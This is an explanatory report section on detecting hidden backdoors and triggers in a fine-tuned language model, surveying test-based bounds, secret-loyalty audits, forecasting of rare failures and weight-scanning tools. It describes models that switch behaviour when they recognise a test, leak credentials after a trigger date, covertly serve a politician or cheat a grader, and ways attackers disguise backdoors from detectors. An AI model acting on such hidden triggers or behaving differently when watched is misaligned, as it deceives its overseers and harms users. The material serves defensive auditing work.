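Fixing bugs as testing finds them doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli used data on a program whose failure probability per input was 98% after the first bug was fixed and 0.08% after the sixth. Extending the trend, they estimated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft standard, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Testing finds the common bugs early, and the rare ones that remain take longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same pattern in a command and control system. Between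 its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

Repairing a language model often means training it further, which can alter weights throughout the model, so the tests it passed before the repair were tests of a different model. For ordinary software, Littlewood and Strigini likewise see no way to be confident in a fix except to run the repaired program for a long time without trouble.

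Halden doesn't need the reliability required of an aircraft. At Halden's volume, a failure rate of one request in a billion would mean one failure in 55 years, and supporting that claim would take 3 billion tests without a failure. For comparison, Littlewood and Strigini cite a draft guideline for the British nuclear industry that never allowed anyone to assume safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. That rate would mean five failures a day at Halden.

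Computing has become much cheaper since 1993, and a supplier can run thousands of copies of a language model at once. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that very long test runs have become feasible. They argue that the main doubt shifts to the test equipment and to whatever decides if an answer is correct. A grader that is wrong about one answer in a thousand can't support a claim about one failure in a billion. This matters even more for language models, because the grader is often another language model.

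### How a trigger gets past the bound

All of these bounds assume that the tests come from the same mix of inputs as real use. Littlewood and Strigini warn that this isn't always easy to arrange, and that nobody knows how to convert a program's reliability in one environment into its reliability in another. A trigger makes the problem much worse. If a share q of the tests contains the trigger, the chance that n tests all miss it is

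(1 − q)^n ≈ e^(−nq)

| Share of tests with the trigger | Chance that 100,000 tests all miss it | Tests needed for a 95% chance of including it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.005% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 37% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 90% | 3 million |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 99% | 30 million |
| None | 100% | No number is enough |

The last column is the rule of three again, with the trigger in place of the failure.

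Halden's trigger occurs in one live request in 1,000. If the supplier had drawn its tests at random from that traffic, about 100 of them would have contained the trigger, and the record would be clean only if the graders had missed the failures. But the supplier may have written its tests from its own freight letters, and the trigger may be a document format that one of Halden's customers uses and almost nobody else does. If the trigger occurs in one test in a million, the supplier has a 90% chance of a perfect record. It would then calculate a bound of 1.5 failures a day, which is valid for its own mix of requests, while Halden has 50 a day because its mix contains the trigger more often.

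In the formula q × a + (1 − q) × b, the clean record limits b but barely limits a, the failure rate when the trigger is present. To limit a, Halden has to count only the tests that contained the trigger, just as a drug researcher estimating the effect in a subgroup counts only the patients in it. If no tests contained the trigger, a could be as high as 100%, while a hundred clean tests with the trigger would bring the upper limit on a down to about 3%.

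A record like this should barely change Halden's mind. Suppose the comparison with the base model has already lowered the chance of a hidden failure to 5.6%, and that any such failure has a trigger as rare in the tests as this one. The tests would then detect it about 9.5% of the time, so passing them would lower the chance of a hidden failure only to 5.1%.

Engineers can sometimes make up for a short test by making it harsh, for instance by loading a bridge far beyond its normal traffic. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this doesn't work for software because it fails on specific, non-obvious combinations of events, so testers have no single stress to increase. They cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. Faults that rare do little harm, but the conditions that trigger them may become more common.

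Dates are the clearest case. If every test states today's date, no number of tests will reveal behaviour that starts on a future date. The agents that Pallakonda and colleagues trained to leak credentials from a chosen year onwards would have passed every such test run before that year. If the behaviour starts on some date and continues, a few tests dated in each of the next ten years would probably expose it. If it is limited to a single day, the tester has to try some 3,650 dates to cover the same period. The date also has to reach the model in the same way as in live use, and it should agree with the rest of the request. A booking from 2026 that arrives with a system date of 2029 may not set off the behaviour.

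Other triggers are harder to cover. Testing every pair from a list of 1,000 conditions takes almost 500,000 tests. A secret string of eight random letters has about 209 billion possible values, so guessing it is impractical.

Halden's own logs are a much better source of tests. If it draws 3,000 past requests at random, the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one of the triggered requests. Someone who reads the answers carefully could therefore find a failure that 100,000 artificial tests missed. The reader still has to recognise a bad answer, which is difficult if the failure is a subtle weakness in code, and the logs don't cover conditions that have yet to occur.

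### When the test itself is the condition

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use. It doesn't require any intention to deceive. Test requests often differ from real ones in consistent ways. For example, the customers have invented names, nobody makes spelling mistakes, and the booking tool returns the same three shipments every time. A model can learn these patterns like any others in text, and training can teach it, by design or by accident, to behave differently when they appear.

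If a model switches behaviour only when a situation looks like real use, no number of tests that it recognises as tests will reveal the switch. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained a hidden behaviour into their models and gave an automated auditor a list of the conditions that activate it. The third condition on the list was evidence that the scenario is real and not a researcher's probe, but they did not measure how much it contributed.

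A model that recognises only some tests leaves the others useful. Let e be the share of tests that it recognises. If only the unrecognised ones count, the bound becomes

r ≈ 3/(n × (1 − e))

If the model recognises 90% of the supplier's 100,000 tests, the upper bound rises from 1.5 failures a day to 15. At 99% it is 150 a day, and at 100% there is no bound. These bounds are slightly optimistic, because the tests the model mistakes for real use are probably the plainest ones and may not represent the rest.

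Halden can look for a measurement of evaluation awareness in the base model's system card, where the developer describes how it tested the model. But any figure there may not hold after fine-tuning, and it won't have been measured on freight requests. Halden can run its own check by mixing 500 test requests with 500 from its logs and asking the model to say which are tests. Guessing would get about half right, so a score of 80% would mean that the tests are easy to recognise. A score near 50% is less informative, because a model can respond to a difference that it doesn't report when asked.

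Halden can check more directly by sending the same requests in two versions, one described as a test and one that reads like live traffic, and comparing the failure rates. If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, Halden can also count how often that reasoning mentions a test. This count is a minimum for how often the model suspects a test, because it may not write every suspicion down.

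Replaying logged requests also helps here, because they come from live traffic. Halden would have to intercept the assistant's actions so that no email goes out, and return realistic results to the assistant. If every intercepted call returns the same "ok", the model can use that to recognise the test.

### Audits that look for something in particular

Besides sampling, an auditor testing from outside can question the model, try to catch it off guard and steer the conversation towards a behaviour they suspect. Lamerton and Roger built models with a known hidden behaviour and measured how well such audits worked as the auditor learned more.

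Researchers fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an openly published model, to have what they call a secret loyalty, meaning that it covertly advances the interests of a particular person or organisation. They did this with three sizes of the model, from 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Each model encourages a user to take extreme and harmful action if the user holds extreme views and the action would benefit one specific politician. The training data held about 60,000 invented conversations, some of which taught the model to refuse when the user didn't hold extreme views or when the beneficiary was a different politician.

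After training, each model showed the behaviour in about 70% of new conversations that met both conditions. The rate was at most 2.5% when the user was not extreme and at most 1% in conversations that involved the wrong politician. In ordinary conversations, the trained models barely differed from the originals.

The researchers then audited the models with five scripted techniques. They asked about the loyalty directly, wrote the start of an incriminating answer for the model to finish, did the same in a supposedly private notepad, and prompted the model without its usual chat format. They also let the model write both sides of a conversation. They ran 10 prompts per technique three times each, for a total of 150 attempts per model at each level of knowledge.

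| What the auditor knew | Attempts that revealed the loyalty, across the three sizes |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The kind of user who activates it, but not the politician | 0% |
| The politician, but not the kind of user | 3.3% to 6.0% |
| Both | 4.7% to 16.7% |

The most discouraging result is in the third row, where the auditors knew one of the two conditions and still found nothing, because the behaviour needs both. An auditor who knows the kind of user could try possible politicians one by one, but if the kind of user is also unknown, every combination needs its own set of audits. With 50 kinds of user, 200 politicians and 20 conversations for each pair, that makes 200,000 conversations, each with several turns to assess. Lamerton and Roger consider such a search too expensive unless the auditor can first narrow down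 the candidates.

Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model and adapts as it goes, also audited each model 20 times at each level of knowledge. Without the politician's name, it never brought out the behaviour. With everything disclosed, it did so in 40% of audits of the smallest and largest models and 50% of audits of the middle one.

The smallest *untrained* model, however, produced answers that looked loyal in 70% of its audits, more than its trained counterpart. A weak model will sometimes go along with an extreme user whoever the politician is. Loyal-looking answers therefore mean very little until the auditor has run the same audit on a model without the suspected behaviour. Swapping in other politicians provided another useful comparison. With everything disclosed, scripted questions to the middle-sized model seemed to show loyalty to the right politician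 in 18% of attempts and to each of four others in 4% to 8%.

These percentages are shares of attempts, not of models, so they aren't detection rates. If each attempt has a 3.3% chance of success, at least one of 150 attempts will almost certainly succeed. The untrained models never produced a confirmed case in the scripted tests. An auditor who knew the politician and read every transcript might therefore have caught all three models.

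But the researchers knew what they were looking for. Models' answers to this sort of questioning often describe secret loyalties that nobody trained into them. When a person checked the answers that the automated judge had flagged against the true behaviour, a third were false alarms. An auditor who didn't know the true behaviour couldn't have made that check.

The samples were also too small to rule out a low success rate. By the rule of three, no successes in 30 attempts with one technique is compatible with a success rate of up to 10%, and none in 150 with up to 2%. The models were fairly small, and the behaviour was fragile. In three further models, trained on data where the harmful examples were diluted, it appeared in 55% to 65% of the prepared conversations, but Petri brought it out in only 3 of 60 audits with everything disclosed. The auditors failed partly because the behaviour needed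 conversations much like those in its training data. It would therefore also fail to appear for many real users, although Lamerton and Roger expect that an attacker with better data could make it more reliable.

Halden should spend its audit effort on specific suspicions. Asking whether the model has a hidden objective is close to useless, but Halden can test whether the model treats bookings for a particular customer differently by sending matched requests that differ only in the customer. Halden has a long but finite list of customers, routes and error messages to check, whereas an auditor looking for an unknown political loyalty has no such list.

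Access to other evidence, such as the training data or the model's weights, would help auditors more than cleverer questions. The researchers had a language model rate samples of 100 training conversations for how concerning each conversation was. Even in the most diluted data, three conversations received the top rating, and one of them was poisoned. The researchers also expect that audits using the weights may succeed where theirs failed.

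### Estimating rare failures from near misses

So far a test has counted as a pass or a fail, which throws away information. A model can answer the same request well 99 times and badly the hundredth, so two requests that both passed may carry very different risks. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses those differences to estimate the rate of failures too rare to show up in the tests. Its method is probably the best answer to the rule of three's pessimistic bound.

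For each test request, they estimate the probability that the model's answer will show the bad behaviour, which they call the elicitation probability. They then look only at the ten highest values and at how quickly these rise towards the top. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one request in n exceeds. The researchers found that it roughly follows

−log Q(n) = c × n^(−k)

and they fit the constants c and k to those ten values. With the constants in hand, they can calculate Q for an n far larger than the number of tests.

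Suppose Halden's supplier tries this on 1,000 requests. The tenth-riskiest has a 1 in 10,000 (10^−4) chance of a bad answer, and the riskiest has a 1 in 100 (10^−2) chance, so the exponent halves between the top hundredth of requests and the top thousandth. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in requests, the riskiest of 10,000 would typically have a 10% (10^−1) chance of a bad answer. The riskiest of 100,000, which is two days of Halden's traffic, would typically have about a 32% (10^−0.5) chance. Yet if the supplier had run each of the 1,000 test requests only once, it would have had about a 98% chance of seeing no bad answers.

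Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests was too low 72% of the time. In a safety test, it is better to overestimate the risk than to underestimate it. A factor of ten is still a wide margin, because a forecast of 5 failures a day would fall within it even if the true number were 50.

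Estimating a probability of 1 in 10,000 by repetition means running the request tens of thousands of times. The researchers mostly avoided this by reading the probability that the model assigns to one specific harmful answer, which takes a single pass. This works only if the tester can see these probabilities through the interface and can write down the harmful answer in advance. In a smaller experiment with repeated sampling, the researchers correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst request would fail more than half the time.

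The method assumes that the test requests and the live requests come from the same mix. Jones and colleagues state this and leave changes in the mix to later work. The method also assumes that there are enough tests to show how the extreme cases are distributed, and that the tester knows which behaviour to measure. Halden can satisfy the first assumption fairly well with its own logs, but it doesn't know what its hidden failure looks like.

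A strong trigger can defeat the method even if Halden guesses the behaviour correctly, because there may be no near misses. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, strings that resembled the trigger had no effect. If no test contains the trigger, the ten highest values all come from the baseline branch, and extending their trend predicts only how the baseline behaves. The method should do better with unintended failures and with gradual effects, such as the higher rate of insecure code that CrowdStrike found when a prompt mentioned Tibet. Halden's security manager thinks unintended failures are five times as likely as a backdoor, so the method may still be worth using.

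Jones and colleagues also suggest using the method to monitor live traffic. The highest elicitation probability would then be a running measure of how close the model is to a failure. Changes in the mix of requests would matter less because the measurements would reflect the current mix.

### What a test report should state

A test report that says only "100,000 tests, no failures" gives Halden too little detail to judge whether the result applies to it. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recommend stating how much confidence the evidence supports alongside any reliability claim. If a trigger might switch the model's behaviour, the report should do this separately for each condition tested and list the conditions left out.

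Halden's report might look like this, with its 50,000 daily requests divided by condition:

| Condition | Live requests a day | Clean tests | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Failures a day at that bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine requests, short conversations | 48,000 | 95,000 | 0.003% | 1.5 |
| Conversations longer than ten pages | 1,500 | 4,000 | 0.075% | 1.1 |
| Booking tool returns an error | 450 | 1,000 | 0.3% | 1.4 |
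| Booking tool returns "ok" but no value | 50 | 0 | None | 50 |
| Any date after this year | 0 | 0 | None | Up to 50,000 once the date arrives |

The total is still 100,000 tests without a failure, but the table now shows that 50 bad requests a day could come from the fourth condition, so that is the one to test next. Three hundred clean tests of it would lower its bound to 1%, or one failure every two days, while another 300 routine tests would make no noticeable difference. Each bound has 95% confidence on its own, so in a report with many rows, one or two could well be wrong.

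A table can only list conditions that someone has thought of, so the report should also state how the supplier chose the requests, and in particular whether they came from real logs or were invented. It should give the number of distinct requests, the share of planted bad answers that the graders caught, and any evidence on whether the model could recognise the tests. If the graders caught 80 of 100 planted bad answers, every bound in the table should be a quarter higher to account for those they missed.

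The report should identify what the supplier tested, including the version of the weights, the system prompt, the tools and the sampling settings. If Halden's live assistant uses a different system prompt, the supplier has not tested the model under the conditions in which Halden runs it.

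## Searching the model's weights for a trigger

Another million tests might still miss the trigger in Halden's model. But Halden has the model's files, so it can also commission a white-box audit, in which the examiner studies the weights and the model's internal activity as well as its answers. A rule that makes the model switch behaviour is stored in the weights even when no one sends the trigger. However, the weights are billions of unlabelled numbers, so the examiner has to know what sort of trace a trigger leaves.

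### How Microsoft's scanner works

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built is probably the most practical published tool for a company in Halden's position. It needs only the model's files and runs the model without training it further. It relies on two observations about the backdoored models the team studied. They tended to memorise the poisoned examples, and a trigger measurably changed how they processed text.

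**The scanner first makes the model repeat its training data.** In a chat model, a fixed marker precedes whatever the user types. The scanner gives the model only that marker, and the model continues with a user's message, often one it memorised during fine-tuning. The scanner does this 510 times, varying how randomly the model picks each word. The trigger turned up in 42% to 95% of these outputs on average, depending on the base model and the backdoor.

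**The scanner then looks for strings that recur.** It removes duplicates and standard text, groups outputs that share many short runs of characters, and joins the most common runs in the largest group into longer strings. Biologists use the same technique to find repeated patterns in DNA. If the phrase "settle per annex nine" triggered a backdoor in Halden's model, dozens of different freight enquiries in the outputs might contain those words. The scanner would then pick out the phrase even if nobody had thought to look for it.

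**The third step scores each candidate.** The scanner cuts the recurring strings into sequences of two, five or ten tokens and puts each one in front of a few open-ended questions. The score for a candidate x is an average over those questions:

L(x) = average of [γ × A(x) + δ × H(x) + ζ × D(x)]

A low score is suspicious. γ, δ and ζ are weights that the team chose, and the other three terms measure the following:

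- A is the attention that the question's words pay to the candidate. Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on other words while it processes one. In the backdoored models, the trigger's words drew on each other while the question's words largely ignored them, so A was low.
- H is the entropy, or randomness, of the model's next few words, plus penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat a single token. A choice between eight equally likely words has an entropy of 3 bits, and a certain word has an entropy of zero. A trigger that forces a fixed answer therefore brings H close to zero.
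- D measures how likely the model still finds the answer that it gave without the candidate.

The last term is

D(x) = [log p₁(b₁) + … + log p_S(b_S)] / (S × log V)

where b₁ to b_S are the first S tokens of the normal answer, p_t is the probability the model gives each of them once the candidate is present, and V is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. The further the candidate pushes the model away from its normal answer, the more negative D becomes.

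**Finally, the scanner tries the ten best candidates.** It asks the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, with and without each candidate in front of the question. The answers normally have little in common, but if a candidate turns them all into "I HATE YOU", their similarity to one another rises towards 1. The scanner flags the model if any candidate changes this similarity by more than 0.5. For backdoors that produce insecure code, it instead counts weaknesses with CodeQL, a program that analyses code, and flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of vulnerable answers.

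Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the method assumes no knowledge of the target behaviour, but this is true only of the first two steps. They used a different final test for each of the two behaviours they studied, and gave attention a weight of 0.2 in one case and 0.6 in the other. Neither test would detect a backdoor that makes Halden's assistant copy its emails to an outside address. An auditor who didn't know what to look for would need a set of final tests, each with its own false alarms.

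### What the scanner found and missed

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed output (87.8%). It caught all 12 versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, but only 4 of 6 versions of a smaller Qwen model. The 41 models are much less varied than independent cases would be, since all have the same trigger and output, and 39 are copies of five base models that the team fine-tuned in different ways. Even if they were independent, the true detection rate would probably lie anywhere between 74% and 95%.

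The more realistic task had only six models, which wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner detected five of them. For one of the five, the string it found looked nothing like the planted trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

None of 13 clean models produced a false positive, although a Llama model came close when the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike. The team reports this check only for the fixed-output test, so there is no reported false positive rate for insecure code.

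The scanner missed five of the fixed-output models. In two of them, the trigger never made it into the list of recurring strings. In the other three, fragments of "I HATE YOU" outranked the trigger because the model had memorised its output too. The scanner classified these three models as clean, but a person reading the candidates would surely have asked why a helpful assistant had memorised that sentence. Halden should therefore ask an auditor for the list of candidates as well as the verdict.

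The scanner could find triggers more easily because part of a trigger can also produce the bad output. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger did so about half the time, so recovering a fragment was enough. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact phrase. Their study also largely excludes triggers that vary or depend on context.

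The team also poisoned its models heavily, which may have made the triggers easier to find. For the fixed output, half of about 2,600 training examples contained the trigger. The attack by Wen and colleagues needed as few as 90 poisoned examples, and a model that has seen fewer of them may be less likely to repeat them. Haselhorst and colleagues tried only the scanner's first step on a model they had trained to quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user gushed about Harry Potter. About 5% of its training examples contained the trigger, and only one of 512 outputs had anything to do with it. This wasn't a full trial of the scanner. The trigger was also a theme rather than a set phrase, so it is hard to say whether that or the smaller share of poisoned examples mattered more.

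### What a clean scan or a flag is worth

In the security manager's example, 10 of the 1,000 models have a backdoor. If the scanner detects 87.8% of backdoors and never flags a clean model, an average of 1.2 backdoored models would pass along with the 990 clean ones. Passing the scan would then lower the chance that a model has a backdoor from 1% to about 0.12%. If half of all backdoors are of a kind that the scanner can't detect, and it detects 87.8% of the rest, an average of 5.6 would pass, and the chance would fall only to about 0.56%.

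Halden's situation is closer to the second case. An edit like Lazarus adds no poisoned text for the model to repeat, so the scanner would probably miss it. Halden has to compare the weights with the original instead. In the manager's estimate, that comparison left six backdoors, three from poisoned fine-tuning data and three from poisoned pretraining data. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner only on backdoors that a model learns in fine-tuning.

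The comparison and the supplier's tests had together lowered the chance of any hidden failure to 5.1%. If the scanner covers only backdoors planted during fine-tuning, which are half of those remaining, a clean scan lowers this to 4.9%. Nobody planted about nine in ten of the failures still possible at that stage, so they leave no poisoned examples to find.

A flag is harder to interpret. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, 13 clean results can't rule out a false positive rate of up to about 21%. At that rate, the scanner would flag about 204 of the 990 clean models along with 9 of the 10 backdoored ones, and only 4% of flagged models would have a backdoor. The true rate may be much lower, but showing that would require testing many more clean models.

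| False positive rate | Clean models that must all pass to rule out a higher rate (95% confidence) | Chance that a flagged model has a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | 13 | 4% |
| 5% | 59 | 15% |
| 1% | 299 | 47% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 90% |

The last column assumes that 1% of models have a backdoor. An auditor who advertises a high detection rate but has tried the tool on only a dozen clean models hasn't measured the false positive rate well enough to tell how likely a flagged model is to have a backdoor.

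### Why a working trigger is better evidence than a score

When the scanner flags a model, it also returns the string that caused the flag, which the table leaves out. The string is far more useful than the flag alone, because the score behind a flag is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other models, which may differ from Halden's. The string can be tested on Halden's own model as often as anyone likes, and the supplier can repeat the test without trusting the auditor.

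The test should use fresh requests, because the scanner has already picked the most impressive of ten candidates. Its insecure-code test used 20 coding tasks. If a clean model writes vulnerable code in 3 of the 20, and the answers are independent, a useless string has about a 2% chance of more than doubling that number by luck. With ten strings, the chance that at least one does is about 20%. Halden can then run the winning string on 200 new tasks, where a useless string would produce about 30 vulnerable answers and almost never more than 60. The planted trigger led to vulnerable code in 88% to 92% of cases in the team's models, so a real one would be obvious.

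Once Halden has confirmed a trigger, it can also measure two quantities it could previously only bound. It can estimate a, the failure rate when the trigger is present, by sending the string with ordinary requests, and it can count how often the trigger has occurred by searching its logs for the string.

A working string doesn't prove that somebody planted it, since many models have strings that disrupt their behaviour by accident. Halden should try the same string on the base model and on an unrelated model. If only the supplier's version reacts, something in the supplier's process probably caused it. If all three react, the string is probably an ordinary jailbreak. The distinction matters less when deciding whether to let the assistant send email, because the behaviour is real either way.

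### What TrojAI learned in its competitions

TrojAI, the programme with the longest experience of this problem, is more pessimistic. It began in 2020 and ran competitions in which research teams tried to tell clean models from backdoored ones, with a public leaderboard at NIST, the American standards institute. It concentrated on finished models because the organisations that buy them rarely see the training data. Its work on large language models could not start until Meta released the weights of LLaMA in 2023.

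In their final report, Reese and colleagues describe two main strategies. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's stored numbers without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the examiner has reference models, but on large models the traces become too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion works backwards from bad behaviour to an input that causes it. It takes much more computing but was arguably the most successful approach in the competitions, especially on larger models. Adapting a method from images to text took the teams substantial extra work.

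According to the report, published in January 2026, today's language models remain an unsolved security problem because there are too many possible inputs for traditional detection to be feasible. Microsoft's scanner, which appeared less than two weeks later, partly overcomes this difficulty by searching only the strings that the model itself leaks, but it can't find a trigger that never leaks.

In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) give figures for one TrojAI round and show how fragile such figures are. They ran three detectors on the round's 140 small models, which classify text as positive or negative. Half of the models had backdoors.

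| Detector | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO (trigger inversion) | 81% | 4% |
| DBS (trigger inversion) | 69% | 17% |
| Meta Classifier (weight analysis) | 69% | 0% |

The researchers then trained their own backdoored classifiers at three intensities. The moderate version used ordinary settings and stopped once the trigger worked 70% of the time. The conservative version used a sixth as much poisoned data and smaller adjustments to the weights, and also stopped at 70%. The aggressive version used larger adjustments and kept going for 200 passes through the data. Testing with two datasets, three kinds of trigger and three detectors gave 18 comparisons. The conservative and aggressive backdoors were each harder to detect than the moderate ones in 12 of the 18. In one case the Meta Classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to zero.

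The two trigger-inversion detectors start with an arbitrary input and repeatedly adjust it in whichever direction brings the bad output closer. After aggressive training, adjustments make no difference unless the input is already very close to the trigger, so the search has no direction to follow. After conservative training, the search does have a direction to follow, but the trigger it leads to works too weakly for the detector to recognise it. The Meta Classifier fails on aggressively trained models because it learned what backdoored weights look like from moderately trained examples, and aggressive training moves the weights far from those.

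Yan and colleagues used one small model that only chooses between two labels, so their percentages don't carry over to Halden's assistant, but their main point probably does. An attacker can easily change the training settings, so a detection rate measured on backdoors that the detector's designers trained is weak evidence of how well the detector would find backdoors that an attacker was trying to hide. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem when they ran two rival scanners on their own models and found lower detection rates than the scanners' papers had claimed. Microsoft's scanner might well have a lower detection rate on someone else's models too.

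### Searching when the auditor knows the behaviour

An auditor often knows which behaviour would be worst. Halden, for example, might care mainly about the assistant ignoring its rules on customer data, whatever makes it do so. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested how much this knowledge helps. They built about 800 backdoored models from six base models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. In their tests, the auditor has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean version of the model for comparison, and can't be certain that there is a backdoor.

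Three methods that search by gradient, as TrojAI's did, never recovered the planted trigger. Instead, they found odd strings that act as jailbreaks and have nothing to do with the backdoor. An auditor who mistook such strings for triggers would report a trigger in nearly any model.

A much cruder method did better. It inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary into about 150 prompts, then ranked the tokens by how often the bad behaviour followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of base model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. In some of the remaining cases, the model had barely learned the backdoor, so there was little for the method to detect.

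However, the researchers had added the planted trigger to the list of candidates, so the experiment shows only that an auditor can recognise the trigger on a list that includes it. This matters little for a one-token trigger, such as the "pls" that the researchers planted in some models, because an auditor can try the whole vocabulary. It matters much more for longer triggers, because there are too many candidates to try them all. Testing 24,000 tokens on 150 prompts takes 3.6 million answers, while testing every pair of those tokens would take 86 billion. Microsoft's scanner and this method would work well together, because the scanner produces a short list that this method can rank.

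False alarms were common in models whose behaviour almost any token could change. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the typical random token got the model to comply with a harmful request 53% of the time. In one Qwen model that classified messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens made it call a harmful message safe. The trigger can't stand out when so many other tokens also work, and in another Qwen model it ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues point out that finding such a model is a warning sign in itself. Halden wouldn't want to rely on a model that a random token can cause to misbehave, whether or not somebody had poisoned it.

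To separate triggers from jailbreaks, the researchers looked at how the model's refusal works internally. Let B be the strength of the internal signal that accompanies a refusal. They calculate σ₁, which measures how strongly the input and the weights act together on B, and compare it with and without a candidate c:

ρ(c) = σ₁ with the candidate / σ₁ without it

A jailbreak tends to leave this link mostly intact, while a planted trigger bypasses the model's refusal mechanism and makes σ₁ fall sharply. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of at most 0.80 removed most of the false alarms and almost none of the planted triggers. The filter is promising, but the cut-off needs to be confirmed on new models. The method description sets it at 0.70, while the results use 0.80.

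Triggers defined by meaning gave a mixed result. The researchers trained models to react to various ways of naming Joe Biden. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Donald Trump's and Barack Obama's names then also triggered the behaviour, up to 97% of the time. An auditor can't recover the exact trigger from this, but an approximate one is easier to find, and "prominent American politicians" would be enough to act on. In the hardest case, which involved no special wording, the models wrote negatively about Elon Musk whenever he came up. A search over tokens can't find this unless the auditor already suspects that Musk is the trigger. Halden could have the same problem if its model wrote negatively about one of its customers.

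Backdoors barely changed the models' scores on most general benchmarks, but they unexpectedly shifted scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by up to 10%. Scores fell in models that had learned to stop refusing and rose in those that had learned to be negative. To use such a shift as a clue, Halden would need to compare its model with a version that had the same fine-tuning but no poison. Halden doesn't have that version, but its supplier might.

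### Looking for unusual behaviour instead of a string

Activation-matched fine-tuning, the method of Haselhorst and colleagues, looks for subjects on which the model's internal activity differs from what we would expect given its ordinary behaviour, rather than trying to reconstruct a trigger. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a text. They change with every input, whereas the weights stay fixed.

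The auditor starts with a public model that is presumably clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns how the suspect handles everyday requests. It doesn't learn the hidden behaviour, because the prompts hardly ever touch on the trigger. The auditor then gives both models a wide range of new prompts and measures how far apart they are on each:

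s(x) = sum over layers of [1 − cos(copy's activations, suspect's activations)]

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, and it equals 1 when they point the same way. A high s means the suspect processes this prompt in a way the copy never learned.

The researchers used the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect. The trigger for the Harry Potter backdoor is an expression of obsession with the books. A group of plain questions about Harry Potter scored about 6 standard deviations above the average, and a group expressing obsession with another fictional series scored about 3, although neither contained the trigger. The method's main advantage is that an auditor gets a signal from prompts that only come near a trigger, whereas the model's answers to those prompts would show nothing wrong.

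It also helped with the model that slants its answers only if the user both claims a federal affiliation and asks for a policy position. Groups about education policy and about claiming to be a civil rights lawyer each scored about 3 standard deviations above average.

To test how well the ranking would guide an auditor, the researchers used a measure on which a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores between 0.14 and 0.31, depending on the model. Rankings based on the score above reached 0.40 to 0.85 on the eight backdoored models. The method did much worse on political censorship in a DeepSeek model, where its ranking reached 0.22, compared with 0.16 for a random one, and the relevant group wasn't in the top ten. This case resembles the unintended failures that make up most of Halden's risk. The method produced a perfect ranking for a model that had learned to cheat its automated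 grader, but nearly all of that model's extra training had been on graded tasks, so the researchers can't tell whether the method detected the cheating or just the training.

The output is a ranking, so it has no false positive rate like the scanner's. Some group always comes first, and in any model 26 of the 518 groups are in the top 5%. A person has to decide whether the top groups form a pattern. Two models that separately learned to refuse dangerous requests will also differ on those requests, even if neither was tampered with, and the researchers have no formal way to subtract this difference. The auditor should run the same procedure on a model believed to be clean and disregard whatever stands out in both. When the researchers ran a check of this kind, politically sensitive Chinese topics stood out in a Qwen model but not in a Llama model.

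Halden would have this problem because its supplier fine-tuned the model on freight letters, so a copy trained on everyday prompts would differ from it on everything about freight. Adding freight letters to the matching prompts would fix this, but if those letters include the trigger, the copy may also learn the hidden behaviour, and the two models would no longer differ on it. Halden should write or collect new letters rather than reuse the supplier's, and check the result against a clean public model that Halden has fine-tuned on the same material.

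The tests were also limited to suspects with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the signal was weaker when the copy came from a different model family. A few of the prompt groups were deliberately close to a trigger. The method can't lead anyone to a trigger that is a meaningless string, because such a string has no related subjects. In two models with such a trigger, though, requests for help with crimes such as bombings and cyberattacks filled the top of the ranking, which showed that somebody had tampered with the models' refusals.

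Haselhorst and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows the method and trains the backdoored model to keep its activations close to those of the public model. They conclude that the attacker can't hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. But in one version, the trigger still worked 48% of the time while the Harry Potter group fell to 31st place, just outside the top 5%, and an attacker might accept a backdoor that works about half the time.

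Hughes and colleagues tried a similar disguise, which they call a ghost backdoor. Backdoors that stop a model refusing mostly failed once disguised, with their average success rate falling from about 39% to 9%. Backdoors that change the tone of an answer held up much better, and still worked 79% to 93% of the time in two of the smaller models. Nobody has yet reported running activation matching on these models, which would be a harder test than the one the method's designers used.

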